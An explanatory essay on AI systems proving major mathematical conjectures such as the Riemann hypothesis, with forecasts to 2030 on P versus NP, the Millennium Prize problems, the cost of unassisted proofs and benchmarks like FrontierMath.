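People understand why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis much better than they understand why the estimate holds. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the main inequality and reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms. He proves none of them outright and takes some of what he needs from the Lean files. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation of everything around the estimate but states that she does not derive the arithmetic bound. This seems to be the part that uses Claude's long chains of theta lifts, and Alpöge says it is the part he knows least about.

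James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques, though it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics". Later attempts to explain the proof have made progress on how much of it used existing techniques. Tao expects that fully understanding the proof will take time and that a human collaborator could help, according to UCLA's *Has AI cracked a 167-year-old math mystery?*.

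Two weeks is very little time, since mathematicians have often needed years to absorb a great proof by a person. But a person who proves a theorem can normally answer questions about the proof, and here the nearest thing to an author who understands the hard part is Claude. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted by The Week, doubts that such a proof is mathematics at all. She compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not in mountaineering. Her comparison fits the announcement better than what followed, since mathematicians are now working through the argument themselves, with AI as a guide.

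### Credit for explaining

If proofs become easy to produce, universities will need another way to recognize good work. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving credit for what he calls motivated explanations. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, acknowledges that the idea suits someone like him. A motivated explanation explains how anyone would think of an idea. A proof usually opens with its definitions, but a motivated explanation may introduce a definition only after showing the problem it solves. It can also start from a wrong idea and correct it, as in the story of Poincaré's conjecture.

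Sanderson concedes that there will never be a version of Lean for such explanations. He thinks people can still judge them fairly well by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. He cites Timothy Gowers's experience as an example of how little credit explanatory work earns now. Gowers spent roughly half his working time for about five years editing a guide to modern mathematics, and said he felt free to do so partly because he already had a Fields Medal.

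AI systems already help with explanation too. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's paper on unique games impossible to read without AI, but when she asked GPT-6 Astra for two of the paper's key claims, it assembled them from statements scattered throughout the text. An anonymous early-career mathematician, whose essay appears in Planet Musings (2026), a site that collects mathematics and physics blog posts, says that GPT explains proofs very well step by step. In a month, the writer had solved so many open problems with it that they could have released ten papers that semester. They don't believe humans will remain the best at explaining mathematics, and they complain that famous colleagues keep repeating that mathematics is about understanding without saying how anyone will get tenure.

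This objection points to a weakness in the cautious position. If mathematics is defined as the understanding that people gain, no improvement in AI could count against the position, so it predicts nothing about what machines will be able to do. Narrower claims could be proved wrong, such as the claim that AI will not soon introduce a concept or question that many mathematicians adopt.

The physicist Matt Strassler, writing on the same site, expects simplification to become more valuable. He recalls that Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman did some of the same calculations in quantum physics, and that Feynman is better known today partly because others could easily use his methods. Strassler thinks AI needs to get much better at simplifying its own proofs. The shortened Riemann proof, which appeared a few weeks after he wrote, is a step in that direction, although it is still 76,000 lines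 of code.

Institutions have begun to respond. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days to draw up recommendations. The organizers included Larry Guth and Mohammed Abouzaid, who had both been involved in First Proof. They urged mathematics departments to adopt what they could of the advice on reviewing and hiring immediately, and to start rethinking how they evaluate research. They expect this to create more work for faculty for a while. The anonymous writer would go further and abolish journals. Researchers would meet in workshops to work through what AI had produced, and earn credit by presenting the lemmas to one another in person.

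## What is still disputed for the years to 2030

The Riemann proof ended the long argument over whether AI could help settle a famous conjecture. Forecasters now disagree about problems that may be even harder, about how cheaply AI can work without a mathematician, and about whether it already beats people on ordinary open questions.

### P versus NP

Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch, he explains it with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one,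 so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. P ≠ NP means that no fast method exists for any of them.

Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof "in my lifetime by man or machine". Eight days earlier, Aaronson had written that he felt, for the first time, that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

Aaronson was reacting to a run of lower bounds, which are proofs that no method of a certain type can beat some limit. One was OpenAI's proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is exactly 2.25. Another, which came out the same evening, concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N steps for N data points. OpenAI's model found a method that takes about N√(log N) steps and proved that nothing much better exists. Gasarch admits in Computational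 Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never thought of a proof that 2.25 is optimal as a possibility. He had planned to wait about 35 days and, if nobody improved the number, to suspect it was the right one.

A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that no efficient method can solve every NP problem. Fortnow points out that these methods include neural networks with every possible setting of their weights, and that researchers can't yet explain why neural networks work as well as they do. He compares using language models on the problem to many cavemen working together to reach the moon.

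Complexity theorists have also proved that several kinds of argument cannot settle whether P equals NP. They call these results barriers, and the oldest is relativization. It involves letting every program consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one kind of question in a single step. As Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different. An argument that would work equally well with any oracle therefore can't settle the question.

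Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the second barrier, natural proofs, in the 1990s. They showed that, if secure codes exist, a proof cannot work by finding a property that is easy to recognize, that most functions have and that no easily computed function has. A test for such a property could tell the scrambled output of a good code from true randomness, which would break the code. A third barrier, algebrization, extends relativization to arguments that turn logical formulas into polynomials.

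In an older post, *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson thought an even bigger obstacle was that many nontrivial problems have fast methods. One is matching, which means pairing up the members of a group so that every pair is acceptable. An argument that the 300-friends problem is hard has to use some feature that matching lacks, or it would also "prove", falsely, that matching is hard.

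According to Aaronson, the November proofs of Valiant's conjecture should escape the natural-proofs barrier because they finish with diagonalization, the trick of building something that differs from every item on a list. Turing's program that defeats its predictor uses the same trick. But the relativization barrier usually blocks diagonalization, and Aaronson could not yet say how the new proofs avoid the algebraic version of that barrier.

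Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the step toward P ≠ NP is smaller than it looks. The November proofs apply to circuits that only add and multiply. A computer can test whether such a circuit ever gives a nonzero answer by feeding it random numbers, and will almost certainly know within a few tries. For circuits built from "and", "or" and "not", the corresponding question is as hard as any problem in NP, so these circuits may be much more powerful. Their nearest equivalent of Valiant's conjecture is that small, shallow circuits cannot count the solutions to an NP problem. Proving that would be a major result, and the November proofs don't imply it.

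Other specialists hold views between these two. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, relays comments from *New Scientist*. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks P versus NP still needs new methods. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond what mathematicians could do before, but says nobody yet knows how widely its tools apply.

Fortnow has predicted AI's progress in mathematics less well than Aaronson. In 2022 he thought software was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he concedes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years, and says he has "given up predicting" what it will prove next. He makes an exception for P versus NP, which he thinks requires techniques that AI won't invent on its own. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*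 (2026), Aaronson recalls being asked at dinner, the night before the apparent AI proof was announced, whether a proof was still several years off. He says he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

Optimists have been wrong about P versus NP before, though. Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, recalls that in the mid-1980s many people believed that the study of circuits would soon settle it. Patrick, a reader of Fortnow's December post, replies that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, so being sure that AI will fail is like being sure that people would have failed for centuries. This is a strong objection to a forecast about a whole lifetime but a weaker one to a forecast for 2030, because it assumes that AI does those centuries of research by then and that not all of it goes into approaches the barriers rule out.

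A proof that a checker accepts, with a statement that specialists agree on, would settle the dispute in Aaronson's favor. If none appears by 2030, the dispute will remain open, because he gave no date. The day before his remark, he wondered whether the proof would come the next day or in a year, and said nobody knew. A proof of the claim about shallow circuits would be more useful to watch for, because if a model produces one, Fortnow can no longer say that the new tools only work on addition and multiplication.

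The answer could also turn out to be P = NP. In October OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Hindustan Times reports. This was the widely held assumption that the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem can still be very hard if the hypothesis is false. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps would refute it but still need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. Fortnow expects that the new algorithm will never beat the solvers already in use. Even so, the refutation lowered Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proofs of Valiant's conjecture raised it to 96%.

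A practical proof that P = NP would threaten much of modern encryption. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reports that companies or the US government might consider such a breakthrough too dangerous to publish. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are already holding back results about codes, though he doesn't know what they are. A forecast about what AI can prove might therefore come true without anyone outside one company knowing.

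### Hodge, Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer and Yang–Mills

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about how many independent solutions in fractions an elliptic curve has. Under the conjecture, this number can be read off from how a function attached to the curve, a relative of the zeta function, behaves at a single point. The Hodge conjecture is that, in a shape defined by polynomial equations, certain features that mathematicians can identify with calculus always come from smaller polynomial shapes inside it.

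OpenAI's October release included results on the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* counts advances related to three of the five prize problems then unsolved, including the Riemann hypothesis. A commentary that thezvi quotes suggests the Hodge and Birch results may be the most significant in the release after the one on Riemann.

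A partial result on the Riemann hypothesis appeared only six weeks before the full proof, but this single case is weak evidence that full proofs will soon follow other partial results. It is also unclear how much the first proof contributed to the second. Mathlib still lacks the definitions needed to state the Hodge conjecture formally, so mathematicians might spend a long time arguing about whether a checked proof had proved the right thing. Someone could add the missing definitions now, before there is a proof to argue about, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis.

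Yang–Mills is nominally the furthest along. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists as exact mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI has announced a proof of only the first part, and the physicists reviewing it have not released it, so outsiders can't judge it. Publishing the proof and then formalizing it in Lean would show whether the first part is solved, but the mass gap would still need a proof.

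Andrei Sobolevsky directs the Higher School of Modern Mathematics at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. RTVI reports that in September, soon after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he forecast that all or most of the five remaining prize problems would be solved within five to ten years. He warned that he would very probably be wrong, and proposed that everyone laugh at the forecast in 2036 if he was. One of the five was solved two months later. "Most" of five means at least three, so for the forecast to hold, at least two of the other four must be solved by a deadline between 2031 and 2036. He could therefore be right even if no more are solved before 2030.

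### The price of working without a mathematician

Litt conceded his bet with Besiroglu more than three years early, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, published on August 10, 2026. He did so before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof. His concession matters a lot because he was also the judge.

The bet's terms are still a good test, because it is hard to name a published result in number theory that clearly reached *Annals* quality without guidance and for under $100,000. Quality is no longer the obstacle. Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the refutation of the unit distance conjecture for the *Annals* "without any hesitation", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. That problem is in geometry, though. Other results miss or meet the terms in different ways:

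| Result | Number theory? | No mathematical guidance? | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | No | Largely, by OpenAI's account | Millions of dollars |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | No, Alpöge steered it | Not published |
| OpenAI's October release | In part | Mostly one prompt each | Roughly 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per family of results, counting failures |
| Five hard Erdős conjectures (GPT-6 Astra) | Possibly some | Yes | Over $44,000 each, counting failures |

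The last two rows suggest that $100,000 is already enough for many good results, but it is unclear whether it is enough for the very best ones. At public prices, the Navier–Stokes tokens would have cost about $6.5 million, or 65 times the limit. To bring the same work within the limit by March 2030, the price would have to halve six times in 42 months, or once every seven months.

It also matters whether the price includes failures. On the page Besiroglu created for the bet, a trader asked whether a few successful papers out of thousands of runs would be enough, or whether the expected cost of each successful paper had to stay under $100,000. One reply favored the second reading. A $300 attempt that succeeds 3% of the time would then cost $10,000 per success, while a $50,000 attempt that succeeds a quarter of the time would cost $200,000 per success and exceed the limit.

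There are signs that strong results are getting easier to produce. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. It takes time proportional to the size of the input and uses no random choices, which solves a major problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model anyone can use, generated the main ideas with minimal intellectual help from people. The three researchers then checked and simplified the argument. The result would not have won the bet, because it is in computer science and the researchers are experts who knew what to ask.

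The matter would be settled if outsiders picked a list of number theory problems, ran a public model on all of them, and published the proofs and the total cost. The FrontierMath Erdős test already comes close, but it lacks an independent judgment of whether the solutions would merit publication in *Annals*.

### Breadth and the fields that lag

In January 2026 Epoch AI released a test made up of open problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, with each problem's significance rated by the mathematicians who contributed it (*FrontierMath*). *About FrontierMath* defines the upper categories by who would care about a solution. A "solid result" is one that a strong researcher would be happy to have as a typical piece of their work, although few people outside the subfield would notice it. A "major advance" would lead the typical person in a broad area, such as number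 theory, to learn at least the outline of the solution. A "breakthrough" is something that the typical mathematician in any field would want to know about.

The first version had 15 problems, of which four were rated "moderately interesting" (the lowest category), five solid results, three major advances and three breakthroughs. According to extrasmall0, AI had solved one of the 15 by spring, a "moderately interesting" one. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had used GPT-5.4 Pro to find a construction for a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points.

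That score is now a poor guide to what AI can do. The Riemann hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture are breakthroughs on any reading of Epoch AI's definition, and neither was on the list. The list is still valuable because it was fixed in advance, so no company could pick the problems after seeing which ones its model had solved. If AI systems solve the six problems in the top two categories before 2030, it will be hard to argue that their successes come from careful selection.

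Two features of the test make its scores harder to interpret. It accepts only problems whose solutions a purpose-built program can check, which favors questions that ask for a particular object, like the hypergraph construction, over those that need a long proof. According to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, the organization also changed its policy on September 16 for problems that people and AI solve together, so totals from before and after that date may not be comparable. OpenAI is the only company that has bought access to the checking programs.

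It is harder to say which fields lag. The title of a January interview with Litt, listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, predicts that mathematical ability "could be jagged for a long time". Signs of this in 2026 included the geometry problem on which no system in First Proof made real progress and the shortage of results in category theory. But the October release covered fields from algebra and geometry to probability and logic, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so no large field seems closed to AI.

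One explanation for the remaining gaps is missing Lean libraries. Another is that some fields mostly need new concepts, which better libraries would not provide. OpenAI's October sweep did not depend on Lean, so its unpublished failures, about 3,600 problems, could help distinguish between the two. If the failures were concentrated in fields where Lean is weak, missing libraries could not be the whole reason.

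### People and machines on a typical conjecture

The Manifold market *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* concerns ordinary research problems. It resolves to yes if, by the end of 2030, a public AI system is more likely than a human mathematician to solve a typical open conjecture within a year. The solution must merit a peer-reviewed paper, and the AI must work without step-by-step guidance and the mathematician without help from AI. In April 2026 a dozen traders put the chance at 18%.

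djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, argues that this has already happened and that the leading systems have recently become superhuman at solving open problems. A rough calculation supports the claim. Suppose the whole field needs 50 years on average to solve a problem of some kind. The chance that it falls in any given year is then about 2%, and the chance for a single mathematician is lower. In the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems with one attempt each, and a typical conjecture should be easier than those. On these numbers, 18% looks much too low.

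The calculation favors the AI in one respect. A mathematician who spends a year on a conjecture usually chose it because they had an idea how to approach it, so their success rate is much higher than 2%. A fair comparison would give the AI the same chosen problems, or give the mathematician a problem at random. The rules of the Manifold question don't specify which comparison to use. Its creator, a doctoral student, promises to follow the prevailing view among mathematicians, so their opinion of AI could decide the outcome as much as any measurement.

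Mathematicians who work without AI are also becoming harder to find. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. By 2030 there may be few unassisted mathematicians left to compare with AI systems. A researcher who wants to make that comparison would need to start soon, by collecting conjectures from new papers, giving them all to a public model, and comparing a year later the number the model solved with the number mathematicians solved without AI.

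On November 10, ten days before the Riemann announcement, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", also moved its broader AI forecasts earlier in "Q3.5 Timelines Update". The update's forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If that happens, the Manifold question will resolve to yes years early, and most of the questions in this section will seem outdated. If no such system exists by the end of 2027, that forecast will have missed, but AI could still beat mathematicians at proving theorems.

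### What could slow progress

Progress depends on companies spending money on mathematics, and their reasons for doing so may weaken. Hindustan Times describes the famous proofs as an unusual form of marketing that has begun to backfire. In September, 28 Fields medalists published an open letter warning that the companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding, and more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group and promising to pay for conferences. Its releases in October and November suggest that the letter has not slowed the company so far.

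Access is a more serious limit, at least for forecasts about public systems. According to Axios, some leading researchers, including people inside the companies, question whether certain future models should be released, or even used internally. If companies kept their best models private, the Manifold question could resolve to no even if one of those models easily outperformed every mathematician. Checking may also become a bottleneck. Many of the October papers run to more than 100 pages, and Hindustan Times expects mathematicians to need years to understand them. Companies can keep producing Lean proofs in the meantime, but it will be hard for others to build on arguments that nobody has understood.

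The supply of suitable problems could also run low. After the Riemann proof, according to The New Indian Express, Terence Tao compared AI's approach to strip-mining, which extracts everything of value and leaves the landscape barren, and said that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". If AI is mainly using up connections between theories that people built over a century, results should come quickly at first and then become less frequent. The early reuse of AI-made arguments suggests otherwise, but it covers only a few weeks. A good test would be to try better models in 2028 on problems that people first posed in 2027. If they solved a smaller share than OpenAI's did in October 2026, Tao's worry would look justified.
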